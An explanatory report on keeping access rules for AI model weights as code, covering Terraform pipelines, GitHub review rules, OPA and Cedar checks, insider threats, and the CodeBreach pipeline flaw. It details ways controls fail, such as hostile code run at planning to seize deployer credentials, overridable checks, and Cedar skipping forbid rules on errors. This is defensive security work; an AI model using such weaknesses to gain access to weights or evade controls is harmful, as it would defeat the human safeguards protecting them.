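# Policy-as-code review of identity and access rules at AI developers

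## Access rules written as code

Any computer system with more than one user needs access control, a way of deciding who may do what. It consists of a list of people, the permissions they hold, and the software that checks each request against that list. At a company that trains large AI models, access control determines who can copy a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), who can switch off the safeguards around the model, and who can approve a colleague's request to do either.

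Policy as code means keeping access rules, and checks on them, as text files that software can test, version and enforce. Administrators have often managed these rules by clicking through settings pages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that rules that keep changing outgrow "firewall consoles and spreadsheets", so a company should write, test and deploy them the way it does software. Policy as code can also help protect against insiders, because software companies already have a procedure for stopping one person from changing important code alone, and they can apply it to access rules written as code.

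### Identities, roles and grants

An identity is an account that a system recognises. It can belong to a person or a program, and *IAM Identities*, a page in the manual for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, covers both under one definition. Newcomers tend to forget the programs, though in many companies a program makes most of the changes to permissions.

A permission is the right to do one thing, such as reading a file or deleting a server. Administrators bundle permissions into roles so they don't have to grant each one separately to hundreds of employees. Anyone given a role gets every permission in it, as Google Cloud explains in its manual, so a person who needed one permission may receive forty. If someone later adds a permission to the role, everyone who holds the role gains it, even though no line naming a person has changed.

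A grant assigns a role or permission to a particular person, group or program. Google Cloud breaks it into the identity that receives the role, the role itself, and the resource the role applies to. The resource can be a single item or a container with many items inside, so one line of text can grant access to many items. On AWS, users and roles have no permissions by default, and an administrator has to write a policy that confers some. AWS stores most of those policies as structured text documents, so in a sense cloud access rules have always been text. Policy as code changes where the master copy is kept and what has to happen before anyone can alter it.

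Rules can also include conditions. A typical rule in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lets a user in only if they signed in with a second factor, their device is managed and up to date, their role is on the resource's list, the time is within business hours, and a risk score is low enough.

Approval rules state who must agree before something happens. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes two designs. Under quorum-based access, two or more administrators must cooperate on a security-critical task. Separation of duties divides the work so that no individual or team can carry out an operation with broad effects alone. Approval rules are also access rules, because if two people from a security team can let anyone in, then who can get in depends partly on who is on that team.

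### What an insider could gain

Access to model weights is unusually valuable. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that someone with the weights could use a model "without deployment protections", and RAND, an American research institute, writes of a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Developers may also hold versions of a model that never had strong safeguards. An insider who can edit the access rules for the weights or these versions can add their own account, and the system will then admit them like any other authorised user. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies govern the AI they use internally, describes one possible outcome, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers receive unrestricted access to the company's next model and, with nobody overseeing them, start using it to consolidate power.

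Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers scenarios in which AI surpasses the best human experts at things like weapons development and cyber offence. It concludes that a handful of people with sole access to such systems could seize control of a state. Access matters well before AI is that capable, though. According to the report, employees of AI companies could already use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails.

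On access controls the report is fairly direct about aims. It regards insiders as the most significant threat, above all senior executives who hold the necessary permissions or might demand them, and it wants security that holds up against even the most senior of them. Its suggestions include these:

- restricting models without guardrails to interfaces that log and monitor their use, or requiring permission from several people;
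- dividing development between teams, and having more than one person review all code used in building a model;
- strong access controls against tampering with the weights or with the development process.

It admits that many of its security measures could slow work down or create legal risk.

The security section gives much less detail on the mechanisms for controlling access rules. It does not specify where a company should keep these rules, who may edit them, or how many people must approve an edit. The recommendation on code review would plainly cover a training script. It would cover a file listing who may read the weights only if the company keeps such a file and regards it as code used in building a model. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but replies that removal gets harder when the safeguards are efficient and people have accepted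 the reasons for them. That may be true, but it concerns company politics. A rule about who can change the access rules is a more mechanical obstacle, and a company could adopt every measure listed above without one, leaving a single administrator able to undo them all quickly.

### Repositories, pull requests and deployment

The mechanical obstacle comes from ordinary software development. A repository is roughly a project's folder that also stores each file's revision history. Engineers save changes to files as commits, each of which has a unique identifier and records what changed, when, and who changed it. They usually do this on a branch, a parallel copy of the files that leaves the main version unchanged. GitHub, a widely used service for hosting code, defines these terms in its glossary.

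To get the change into the main version, the engineer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one branch into another. The pull request shows the old and new text side by side so that colleagues can comment line by line, and automated tests can run against it. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the page also shows what is still required before the merge, such as a review or a completed check. Once those requirements are met, someone merges the change.

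Engineers could bypass review and checks if they could write directly to the main version, so an administrator can protect that branch. GitHub then refuses any merge that lacks the required approvals or has not passed the required checks. A repository can also have code owners, who are the people or teams responsible for particular files. GitHub automatically asks them for a review when a pull request changes those files, and the repository's settings can require their approval before merging.

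A merge only changes text, so something must then apply the new text to the live system. This can be done with infrastructure as code, which means describing cloud resources in files that a tool uses to create them. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) describes how engineers declare servers, storage and networks in Terraform, a leading tool of this kind, which turns the declarations into instructions to the cloud provider. Engineers can declare grants in the same way. Many companies have a program run the tool after each merge, so that no one needs to change the live permissions by hand. The program uses an account called the pipeline identity, which doesn't belong to any particular person. Because this account must be able to change permissions, it is one of the most powerful in the company.

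### Grants, checks and approval rules as separate files

"Policy as code" can mean that access grants, automated checks on those grants, or approval rules are written as code. A grant gives a group a role on a resource. A check is a small program that reads a proposed change and flags it if it breaks a rule. An approval rule states who must approve a change to a given file.

Checks run in a policy engine, software that evaluates a request or a proposed change against written rules. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine as returning an outcome such as allow, warn or deny, separately from the application that made the request. In the paper's example, an organisation wants every server it rents to carry a label for auditing and cost tracking, and a short rule checks the changes Terraform is about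 to make and reports any server without one. The same few lines would check access if they looked for roles given to anyone outside an agreed group instead of missing labels.

Foalem and colleagues left Terraform out of their survey of policy tools because its main purpose is to create infrastructure. A Terraform file describes what should exist, whereas a policy describes what the company would accept, including in files that nobody has written yet. In the 399 public GitHub repositories they studied, the engine Open Policy Agent appeared in 29% and Cedar, a policy language, in 4%. These figures are weak evidence about how companies guard anything important, since the survey covered only open-source projects and over a third of them were documentation. They do suggest which tools engineers are likely to have encountered.

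A company can have one of these kinds of file without the others. For example, it might keep its grants in a repository but run no checks on them, and leave the approval rules on a settings page that nobody has looked at for a year. A bad grant exposes the resource it names, while a weak approval rule lets someone rewrite the grants and delete the checks.

### An invented developer

Suppose an AI developer keeps its grants in a repository named access-rules. One role, weights-reader, allows its holders to read the weights of the company's models, and it belongs to a group of 12 people. In simplified form, the relevant text looks like this:

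```
group: weights-team
members:
  - a.lindqvist
  - b.moreno
  # and ten more names

grant:
  role:  weights-reader    # may read, may not alter or delete
  to:    weights-team
  on:    model-weights
```

A reader with no training can see what this rule does, which is much of its value. To add a thirteenth name, someone opens a pull request with one new line. Two members of the six-person security team must approve the merge, and the author's own approval does not count. A pipeline identity named access-deployer then applies the change to the live system. The two-approval requirement is a setting on the code host, which three organisation administrators run.

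A useful measure of how hard it is for someone outside this group to get at the weights is the smallest number of distinct people who must cooperate to obtain the permission, taken over every available route. The pull request route requires three people, the author and two approvers. It still requires three if the author sits on the security team, because two of the other five members must approve. An approver who only skims the change counts as cooperating, even if they don't understand it. When the author is outside the team, any two of its six members can approve the change, which gives 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 possible pairs. Adding people to the team to speed up reviews increases the number of pairs.

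The number is already one, not three, for the 12 people in the group, and reviewing future changes will not alter that. For everyone else, it is three only if no shorter route exists. If a single administrator can lower the approval requirement, or a single engineer can take over access-deployer, the true number is one, regardless of what the repository's settings page shows.

### Asking for access and changing the rules

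Suppose an engineer outside the group needs the weights for an afternoon to track down a fault, and the existing rules let an approval service grant weights-reader for four hours if two members of the security team agree. She states her reason, they agree, and the access ends automatically. This is a run-time grant, and it changes no file in access-rules. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends a similar arrangement, in which nobody has lasting access to critical systems and staff ask a coworker for time-limited access with a business justification.

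Or she could propose a change to the rules that adds her name to the list of members. The afternoon's work would be the same, but her access would last until somebody thought to remove it.

In a basic cloud set-up, an access request is hard to distinguish from a change to the access rules. Google Cloud describes a user who lacks a permission asking an administrator for it, and the administrator granting a role, which means editing the policy on the resource. One administrator can make that change alone. Moving the policy into a repository lets other people see the edit before it takes effect. An approval service handles routine requests separately, which leaves few enough edits for people to read properly.

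The difference between using a rule and changing it is greatest for approval rules. A one-character edit to the approval service's configuration could reduce the number of approvals a request needs from two to one. The edit wouldn't immediately give anyone access, but an insider with one friend on the security team could then get the weights whenever they liked, four hours at a time, and every request would follow the rules. An investigator who compared the access log with the current rules would find nothing wrong. The change would be recorded in the commit that made it, if there was one.

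## How a proposed change becomes a live permission

Suppose the engineer who needed the weights for an afternoon moves to a team that needs them every week. Her manager agrees that she should have lasting access, so she makes a one-line edit adding her username, j.novak, to weights-team, the group that holds weights-reader. If the company uses GitHub and Terraform, the edit goes through the steps below.

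| Step | Input | Output | Who or what can stop it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | The current file | A changed copy on a branch | The author | None yet |
| Signed commit | The changed copy and the author's signing key | A commit with an identifier and a signature | The author, or the code host if it rejects unsigned commits | The branch's history |
| Pull request | The branch | Old and new text side by side | The author or a maintainer, by closing it | The discussion and the commits |
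| Automated tests | The proposed files | Pass or fail | Any required test that fails | The test log |
| Plan | The proposed files, the state file and the live system | A list of the changes Terraform would make | An error in the files, or anyone allowed to cancel the run | The plan output |
| Human approval | The text comparison and the plan | Two approvals | A security team member who requests changes | Names and times of approvals |
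| Merge | The approved branch | A new main version | The code host, if a requirement is unmet | A commit on the main branch |
| Apply | The merged files and access-deployer's credentials | A live membership | A final approver, if the company requires one | The run log and the cloud's audit log |
| State update | The result of the apply | A state file that includes the new member | Nobody, in normal running | A new version of the state file |

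Unless the company adds a final approver, nobody has to look at the change again once it has merged.

The signature matters because Git, the program that records the commits, lets people enter any author name. To sign a commit, j.novak's computer combines the commit's contents with a private key that only she should have, and the code host checks the result against her public key. A valid signature shows that someone with her key signed exactly this commit, but that person may not have been her.

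Her name is also missing from later records. The cloud's audit log will show that the member was added by access-deployer, which made the change. HCP Terraform, a hosted service from Terraform's maker HashiCorp, does not link its user accounts to those on the code host, and HashiCorp's *Security model* advises treating them as separate identities. The service does keep plan output, approvals and apply records for each run, according to HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform is the control plane for AI-driven infrastructure*. To trace a live permission back to a person, an investigator needs the commit's identifier stored with the run.

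### Plan, apply and the state file

Terraform changes a live system in two steps. To make a plan, it reads the current condition of the live objects, compares the files with its own record of those objects, and proposes whatever changes would make the live system match the files. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* sets out this sequence and notes that planning alone does not carry out the changes. Applying does. For j.novak's edit, a simplified plan would look like this:

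```
+ add j.novak to weights-team

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

Terraform keeps its own record in a state file, whose main purpose, according to HashiCorp's *State*, is to link each object declared in the configuration files to a real object in the cloud. Without the link, Terraform couldn't match the line naming b.moreno to the entry for that membership in the cloud's database. After the apply, Terraform records a link for j.novak as well.

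HashiCorp advises against keeping Terraform's state file in the repository, because the file needs a lock to stop two runs writing to it at once and often contains secrets. HashiCorp's *Sensitive Data in State* gives a database's initial password as an example, and says that Terraform stores the file as plain text when it is on an engineer's own machine. Write access to the file also needs to be restricted, because a Terraform command can remove an object from the file while leaving it in the cloud, unmanaged. If that object is a grant, someone can then delete its line from the repository and the grant will remain.

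Reviewers should read the plan as well as the text because a small edit can have several effects. If somebody had reused the list of weights-team members a year ago to decide who may delete access logs, the text comparison for j.novak's change would still show one new line. The plan would show two additions, and the second would let her delete the record of how she used the first. Few reviewers know the whole repository well enough to spot this from the text alone.

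Reading only the plan would also be a mistake. The plan lists changes to cloud objects, so deleting a test doesn't alter it, and an edit that makes Terraform run an extra program during planning may not alter it either.

### When the applied change differs from the reviewed one

Terraform usually does not apply the plan that reviewers see on a pull request. In HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation*, plans made for code review are throwaway, and the pipeline computes a new one from the main branch after the merge. HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* warns that the two plans can differ if other changes merged first or somebody altered the live system in the meantime.

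Suppose two reviewers approve j.novak's change on Monday after reading a plan that only adds her to a group with access to model weights. On Tuesday, the security team begins to suspect c.okafor, an existing member of the group, and removes him from the live system by hand, intending to update the file later. On Wednesday, someone merges Monday's pull request. The pipeline computes a new plan, finds c.okafor in the file but not in the live group, and adds both people. c.okafor can access the weights again, but the change history shows only j.novak's approved change.

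The remedy is to save the plan to a file. When someone later applies that file, Terraform makes only the changes listed in it, according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*. A plan saved on Monday and applied on Wednesday would have added only j.novak. A plan saved after the merge would have listed both names, and someone reading it before the apply could have asked why.

A saved plan becomes stale if another run changes the state file first. HashiCorp's *The CLI-driven remote run workflow* describes how HCP Terraform detects and discards stale plans. If a manual change hasn't reached the state file, Terraform still treats the plan as current. In c.okafor's case this is safe, because Monday's plan goes ahead without restoring him. But the next plan will propose restoring him, so the security team still has to correct the configuration file.

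HCP Terraform groups managed resources into workspaces, and it offers separate saved plans only for workspaces with no linked repository. In a linked workspace, a change has to arrive through a merge. The service can then show the team the final plan and wait for approval, which gives much the same protection unless the team has set it to apply changes automatically.

Each approval has to apply to one particular plan. HashiCorp recommends keeping only one plan outstanding at a time, since applying one invalidates any others made against the same state. The pipeline should also check that the file it applies is the one the reviewer read, for instance by comparing cryptographic fingerprints. Otherwise, someone with write access to the storage where the plan is kept could replace it after review. The company should also restrict who can read that storage, because a saved plan contains the full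 configuration and any secrets in clear text.

The final approval may not come from a second person. GitHub lets a company require a reviewer's approval before a deployment goes ahead, but for a time reviewers could approve deployments they had started themselves. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced an option to prevent this, which an administrator has to turn on.

This process requires a second reading of every change. That may be too much for a large company that deploys hundreds of times a day, but a list of who can read the model weights should change far less often.

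### Deploying on a merge or restoring continually

The pipeline described so far runs when someone merges a change and then stops. The alternative is a controller, a program that continuously compares the live system with the declared state and corrects any difference. Argo CD and Flux are open-source controllers for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. Argo CD reverses manual changes only if an administrator has enabled this.

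If an administrator adds a friend to weights-team by hand without authorisation, a controller can remove the friend within minutes, as long as it manages the group's whole membership. With merge-triggered deployment, the friend stays at least until the next run, which could be months away if the file rarely changes.

The same behaviour is a problem in an emergency. If a controller had been running when the security team removed c.okafor by hand on Tuesday, it would have restored his access before anyone merged a change. The team would have had to pause the controller or get the removal through review first, and neither is a good option while somebody may be copying the weights.

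A controller in its usual automatic mode applies a merged change without pausing for a person to read the final plan, so reviewers must decide from the pull request alone. It also needs its permissions at all times, whereas a pipeline needs them only for the few minutes an apply takes.

Merge-triggered deployment, with a human reading the saved plan, seems the better choice for a list as short and sensitive as the one naming who can read model weights. The company can get part of the controller's advantage by running a plan every hour and raising an alarm if it proposes any change. That would detect many manual edits without reversing the ones the security team made on purpose.

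### Why the pipeline identity is so powerful

The account access-deployer needs permission to add people to weights-team, so anyone who controls it can add themselves and read the weights, even if the account itself has no permission to read them. The same goes for every other role it manages. A company that puts all its grants through one pipeline has created an account that can obtain nearly any permission in the company in one or two steps. Misuse is also hard to notice because the account routinely changes permissions.

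Splitting the account can limit the damage. A pipeline that manages only the grants over weights can have its own identity and repository, so the identity for ordinary servers cannot change those grants. This does not protect the weights pipeline itself, where the main danger comes at the plan stage, before any change is applied.

Teams like to plan every pull request automatically so that reviewers have something to read, but this runs files that nobody has approved yet. Terraform files can call plug-ins and small outside programs, some of which run during planning. HashiCorp's *Security model* states that both plan and apply in HCP Terraform can execute arbitrary code, with access to the same variables and state. It treats permission to plan as equivalent to permission to write, and it excludes malicious commits from the threats the service is meant to stop. Atlantis' *Security*, the guidance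 for an open-source tool that runs Terraform from pull requests, likewise states that approvals before the apply "are not enough".

If the pipeline plans with access-deployer's credentials, j.novak could obtain them by opening a pull request. She would need no approval, and she could close the pull request before anyone read it. She could then add a member to weights-team on her own, which takes three people under the two-approval rule.

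The Atlantis project suggests installing approved plug-ins in advance and cutting the planning machine off from the internet, so that hostile code cannot send out what it finds. A team can also require a person to review the pull request before the plan runs, but this works only if the reviewer reads the files carefully without a plan to help.

### Read-only planning and short-lived tokens

A stronger protection is to give the plan its own read-only credentials, since planning only needs to read the live system. HashiCorp's *Use dynamic credentials with the AWS provider* explains how to do this with two AWS roles. HCP Terraform issues a signed token for each run that includes the organisation, the workspace and the phase (plan or apply). AWS checks those details before issuing temporary credentials for the matching role. If an administrator uses a wildcard for the phase, both phases get the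 same role.

An example from AWS gives the planning role read-only access to all of a company's AWS resources. That is reasonable for a company worried about someone deleting its servers, but read access is enough to steal model weights. At an AI developer, the planning role should be able to read the access rules for the weights but not the weight files. It will usually need to read the state file too, which is another reason to keep secrets out of that file.

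The arrangement also depends on the token describing the run correctly. In September 2024, HashiCorp fixed a fault in which the credentials contained incorrect information about the run and runs failed to get the role for their phase (*HCP Terraform Dynamic Credentials failure to assume role based on run phase*, 2024). AWS identifies the phase only from the token, so if a token labels a plan as an apply, the plan gets the more powerful role.

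GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, can log in to a cloud provider without a stored password. Older pipelines kept a cloud password as a secret in GitHub and presented it on every run, so anyone who copied it could use it until somebody changed it. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes a newer method, in which each job receives a token naming its repository, branch and workflow. The cloud provider checks these against conditions set in advance and returns credentials that last only for that job. GitHub's sample token expires 300 seconds after it is issued.

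For access-deployer, the condition should name the access-rules repository and its main branch. A job running from j.novak's unmerged branch would then get no token. If the condition names only the repository, a job on any branch can get one, and the token's short lifetime is of limited help. Five minutes is long enough to add a member to a group, and the membership remains after the token expires.

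The pipeline's instructions are another weak point because they are usually a file in the same repository. GitHub Actions used to run the version of that file in the commit that triggered it, so anyone who could push a branch could rewrite the instructions first. Since December 2025, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), workflows started by one risky type of pull request event have always come from the repository's default branch. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) added central rules on who and what may start a run, which it checks before the run begins. Atlantis takes its custom build commands from the pull request's branch, and its documentation lists malicious commands among the ways an attacker could exploit it.

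### The CodeBuild flaw

In January 2026 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a case in which the rule for starting a pipeline failed. CodeBuild is an AWS service that builds and tests software in response to repository events, such as a new pull request. AWS used it on several of its own public repositories, where anyone with a GitHub account could propose a change. To keep strangers from starting builds, four of these repositories had a filter listing the account numbers of trusted maintainers.

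The filter listed account numbers separated by vertical bars, which CodeBuild treats as a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. Unless marks tie the pattern to both the start and end of the text, it matches anything that contains it. If the approved number were 123456, account 91234567 would also pass. GitHub assigns account numbers in sequence, so new, longer numbers regularly contain older, shorter ones. Wiz's *CodeBreach* estimates that a new number containing any given six-digit number appears about every five days.

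The researchers acquired an account with a matching number and opened a pull request on the repository for AWS's JavaScript toolkit, which the AWS console itself uses. The build ran their code, which gave them the credentials of an automation account with full administrator rights over the repository. They could then have written directly to the main branch or approved any pull request, but they stopped and reported the problem to AWS on 25 August 2025. Within two days, AWS had added the missing marks to the filters and revoked the token.

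The vendor's account, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), agrees on the main facts but attributes the flaw to "project-specific misconfigurations" and says that CodeBuild itself was not at fault. AWS also reports that it searched its logs and found that nobody else had used the flaw, and that the researchers put no inappropriate code into the repositories.

AWS is right about the filter, since the service interpreted the pattern as documented. But the mistake was so serious because the build environment held powerful credentials while running an outsider's code, which has more to do with how the service works. AWS seems to have accepted this in practice, since it added protections for credentials held in a build's memory. It had reason to, because AWS (2025) had earlier confirmed that a real attacker extracted access tokens for two other AWS repositories from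 CodeBuild. According to Wiz, malicious code from that episode reached users of a coding extension and failed only because of a typing error.

In this type of error, an access rule admits more people than its author intended. A reviewer who saw the filter would probably have read it as a list of approved people and moved on. A test using an account number that should be rejected, but is close to an approved one, would have caught the error.

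Adding the two marks repaired the filters, but the broader repairs are meant to protect against another filter failing. Wiz recommends giving each project its own token with as few permissions as possible, ideally from an account with no special rights. It also points to a newer CodeBuild setting that requires someone's approval before a build from a pull request can run.

The access-rules repository would be private, which would keep out strangers. But any employee who can open a pull request there would be in roughly the same position as the researchers, and an automation account with administrator rights over the repository would let that employee approve their own access.

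## Automated checks in Open Policy Agent and Cedar

A policy engine can check a proposed change before deployment, or decide a request when somebody tries to use a permission. A check before deployment can't account for how people will use the permission, such as whether they will be on a company laptop. A decision on a request can, but it applies whatever rules are in force, including a bad rule that somebody recently merged. A company guarding model weights therefore has reason to use both. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose engine that suits checks before deployment, and AWS designed Cedar to decide requests.

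### Checking a plan with Open Policy Agent

The Open Policy Agent (OPA) tutorial *Terraform* explains how to check a Terraform plan. An engineer saves the plan, converts it to JSON (a structured text format) and gives it to OPA with the rules. The JSON lists each object in the plan with its type, the action Terraform would take, and its properties before and after the change.

OPA's rules are in a language called Rego. Suppose the security team decides that every grant of weights-reader must have an expiry date and must go to weights-team. If grants appear in the plan as a type of object called access_grant, the rule could look like this:

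```
package weights

# Find every weights-reader grant that would exist afterwards
grants contains r if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    r.type == "access_grant"
    r.change.after.role == "weights-reader"
}

# Object if a grant has no expiry date
deny contains msg if {
    some r in grants
    object.get(r.change.after, "expires", null) == null
    msg := sprintf("%s has no expiry date", [r.address])
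}

# Object if a grant goes to anyone except weights-team
deny contains msg if {
    some r in grants
    r.change.after.to != "weights-team"
    msg := sprintf("%s is not for weights-team", [r.address])
}
```

A block takes effect only if all the conditions inside it hold. Each "deny" block that takes effect adds a message to a list of objections, so one grant can produce two messages. The `object.get` line looks up the expiry date and returns null if there isn't one.

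Here is the result for a change that renews the team's grant until March, and for another that gives the evaluations team permanent access:

```
access_grant.team
  role: weights-reader   to: weights-team   expires: 2027-03-31
  deny: []

access_grant.evals
  role: weights-reader   to: evals-team     expires: null
  deny: ["access_grant.evals has no expiry date",
         "access_grant.evals is not for weights-team"]
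```

The first change passes because the list is empty. The rule also checks any objects in the plan that Terraform would leave unchanged. The team therefore has to add an expiry date to its existing permanent grant before enabling the rule, or that grant could cause unrelated changes to fail.

The rule misses access gained through group membership. When j.novak adds herself to weights-team, Terraform creates a group membership but changes no grant, so OPA returns an empty list even though she will be able to read the weights. A second rule could require an expiry date on each membership, but OPA can't check whether she needs the access. That rule would also accept an expiry date in 2099 unless the team added a maximum length.

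### Values missing from the plan

Some values don't exist until Terraform applies the change. If a pull request creates a group and grants it weights-reader, the cloud provider may not assign the group's identifier until it creates the group. The plan then has no value for `to`. In Rego, comparing a missing value with "weights-team" gives neither true nor false, so the condition does not hold and the last block does not flag the grant. The grant passes if it has an expiry date.

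Using `object.get` there too fixes this, because a missing recipient then becomes null and fails the comparison. The Open Policy Agent tutorial advises engineers to confirm, before writing a policy, that the plan contains the information they need. For grants over model weights, it seems reasonable to reject any change whose role or recipient is unknown at the plan stage.

A wrong input path causes a similar problem. HCP Terraform can run OPA checks itself and passes a change if the list of objections is empty, according to HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*. It puts the plan under `input.plan`, one level deeper than in the rule above. If the team copied the rule into HCP Terraform without changing the path, OPA would find no grants and pass every change without reporting an error.

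HCP Terraform evaluates OPA rules only after a successful plan, which is too late to stop hostile code that runs during planning. A newer HashiCorp framework, tfpolicy, can check plug-ins and shared modules before Terraform downloads them, so a company could refuse any it hasn't approved. InfoQ's *Terraform Introduces tfpolicy, an HCL-based Policy-as-Code Framework* (2026) reported the framework's public beta in July 2026.

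HashiCorp's *Introducing tfpolicy* also describes checks after deployment, when the missing values are known. These checks would find a grant to the wrong group, but only after the group had access. For a list of who can read the weights, they therefore work better as an alert than as a replacement for the check on the plan.

### Unit tests for policies

A rule that never matches anything gives the same result as a working rule that finds no violations. The Open Policy Agent tutorial has an example of this in a policy that scores each plan by how many servers and server groups it would create, change or delete. The policy approves a plan that scores below 30 and makes no changes to IAM, the AWS system for identities and permissions. The tutorial suggests using such a policy to approve routine changes automatically.

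To find IAM changes, the policy looks for objects whose type is exactly `aws_iam`. Terraform's real types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`, so they never match. A plan that only created a new administrator role would score zero, and the policy would approve it. A company that replaced human review with a copy of this policy would let access changes through automatically, which the policy was meant to prevent.

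A unit test could have caught this. It runs one rule on an invented input and compares the result with the expected one. For the weights rule, a test could be:

```
# A grant to another team must cause one objection
test_rejects_other_team if {
    count(deny) == 1 with input as {"resource_changes": [{
        "address": "access_grant.test",
        "type": "access_grant",
        "change": {"after": {
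            "role": "weights-reader",
            "to": "evals-team",
            "expires": "2027-03-31"
        }}
    }]}
}
```

The command `opa test` runs the test. If somebody later deletes the block about weights-team, the list will be empty and the test will fail. The company can make the test a required check on every pull request, but reviewers still have to notice if a pull request deletes both the block and the test.

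Tests can be faulty too. A sample policy from HashiCorp reports a violation when a workspace is set to apply changes automatically. The sample test runs the policy on an invented workspace with that setting, but it only checks whether `deny`, the list of violations, is true. Even an empty list counts as true in Rego, so the test would pass if the policy caught nothing. Engineers can find such faults by temporarily breaking the rule and checking whether the test fails.

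According to env0, a company whose blog covers Terraform and OPA, the release of OPA 1.0 in December 2024 also broke older Rego syntax. HashiCorp's samples still use the older syntax, so a team using them with a recent version of OPA may have to convert them first.

### Who can override a failed check

Sentinel, HashiCorp's own policy tool, has three enforcement levels. According to HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels*, an advisory policy produces only a warning when it fails. A soft mandatory policy that fails stops the change unless somebody overrides it. A hard mandatory policy must pass unless somebody removes it.

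The enforcement level is set outside the policy's text, so a reviewer who reads only the rule can't tell whether it blocks anything. The default is advisory, so if an engineer writes a rule about model weights and forgets to set the level, every violation will go through with a warning.

The same word can also mean different things in different tools. HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform* and *View policy enforcement results* give the levels below. Sentinel appears twice because HCP Terraform can run it in two modes, which HashiCorp calls policy checks and policy evaluations.

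| Tool in HCP Terraform | Warns only | Stops the change, but someone can override it | Stops the change with no override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel policy checks | Advisory | Soft mandatory | Hard mandatory |
| Sentinel policy evaluations | Advisory | Soft mandatory and hard mandatory | None |
| OPA | Advisory | Mandatory | None |
| tfpolicy | Advisory | Mandatory overridable | Mandatory |

An administrator can also allow overrides for a group of policies, including hard mandatory ones. According to HashiCorp, this setting takes precedence over the individual policy's level.

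A user with the "manage policy overrides" permission can override a failure by clicking a button on the run's page. The change then continues, and the override applies only to that run. Members of the organisation's owners team have this permission automatically. HashiCorp's *Organization permissions* also describes how to delegate overrides to the managers of individual projects and workspaces. According to that page, only soft mandatory policies can be overridden, but according to HashiCorp's other pages, the same permission can override OPA's mandatory policies. A company should test an override on a harmless change before relying on it.

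The pull request route to the weights already takes three people, and an overridable check doesn't necessarily add a fourth. If one of the three can override the failure, the three of them can still put through a grant to the wrong team. A fourth person is needed only if whoever overrides the check cannot also write or approve the change. HashiCorp's description of the override permission includes no such condition, so the company would have to impose it by choosing who belongs to each team.

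A check with no override seems worth the inconvenience for a rule about who may read model weights. If the rule blocks a legitimate change, the team has to amend the rule first, but that should be rare because the list of permitted readers is so short. Anyone who can edit or delete the rule can still bypass it.

A policy can also fail to run, for example because of a syntax error. HashiCorp's *Sentinel Policy Check is hard failed on Soft mandatory Policies* explains that in Sentinel such an error stops the run and nobody can override it, even if the policy is only soft mandatory. Cedar treats errors very differently.

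### Deciding requests with Cedar

Programmers often write access rules into the application itself. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, give the example of a to-do list program that checks in turn whether the user is an administrator, the list's owner, a reader or an editor. A programmer could easily leave out a "not" or nest the conditions wrongly, and an auditor would have to read the program to find out who has access. With Cedar, the program instead queries the Cedar engine about each request.

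Suppose the AI developer serves its weights through an internal download service that uses Cedar. Two rules might be:

```
// Members of weights-team may read the weights
permit (
    principal in Team::"weights-team",
    action == Action::"readWeights",
    resource == Store::"model-weights"
);

// Nobody may read them from an unmanaged device
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"readWeights",
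    resource == Store::"model-weights"
)
unless { context.managedDevice };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request. The context holds facts about the request that the service supplies, such as the time or the kind of device. Cedar's manual calls the part in round brackets the scope. It must include the principal, action and resource, but each can be either named or left open. Optional conditions, beginning with "when" or "unless", follow the scope.

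Cedar denies a request unless at least one permit rule applies to it. If a forbid rule also applies, it overrides every permit rule, regardless of their order or which files they are in. The second rule above therefore limits every present and future permit for reading the weights. A reviewer can be sure that a new permit rule won't cancel an existing forbid rule.

For b.moreno, who belongs to weights-team, and j.novak before she joins it, the rules give these results:

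| Request | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| b.moreno, managed device | Applies | Does not apply | Allow |
| b.moreno, unmanaged device | Applies | Applies | Deny |
| j.novak, managed device | Does not apply | Does not apply | Deny |
| b.moreno, no device information | Applies | Error | Allow |

### When Cedar ignores a forbid rule

The last row of the table shows a security hole. If the download service sends no value for `managedDevice`, Cedar can't evaluate the forbid rule's condition, so it records an error and ignores the rule. The permit rule still applies, and b.moreno gets the weights. If the service gets the value from the company's list of managed devices and omits it for unlisted devices, this could happen whenever b.moreno uses a personal laptop.

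This behaviour is intentional, and Cedar's manual calls it "skip on error". The source code of Cedar version 4.11.0 contains no other way to handle such an error. One argument for it is that a faulty rule about one resource could otherwise block requests for many others. Skipping a permit rule is also safe because it can only reduce access, but skipping a forbid rule can give someone access that the company meant to prevent.

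The simplest repair is to check that the value exists before using it:

```
unless { context has managedDevice && context.managedDevice };
```

If the value is missing, the first half is false and Cedar never evaluates the second half. The forbid rule then applies, and Cedar denies the request. The blog One Cloud Please recommends this fix in a nearly identical case. It also suggests that the application could refuse any request for which Cedar reports an error. The application can detect these errors because Cedar lists the faulty rules alongside its decision. For model weights, the download service should probably do both, because the second measure also covers unforeseen errors.

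Cedar also has a validator, which looks for these mistakes before anyone deploys the rules. The company writes a schema, a file that lists the types of users and resources, their properties, the possible actions, and the information each request should contain. The validator checks every rule against the schema. If the schema marks `managedDevice` as optional, the validator rejects the original forbid rule because it uses the value without checking that it exists. It also catches misspelt property names and warns about rules that can never apply.

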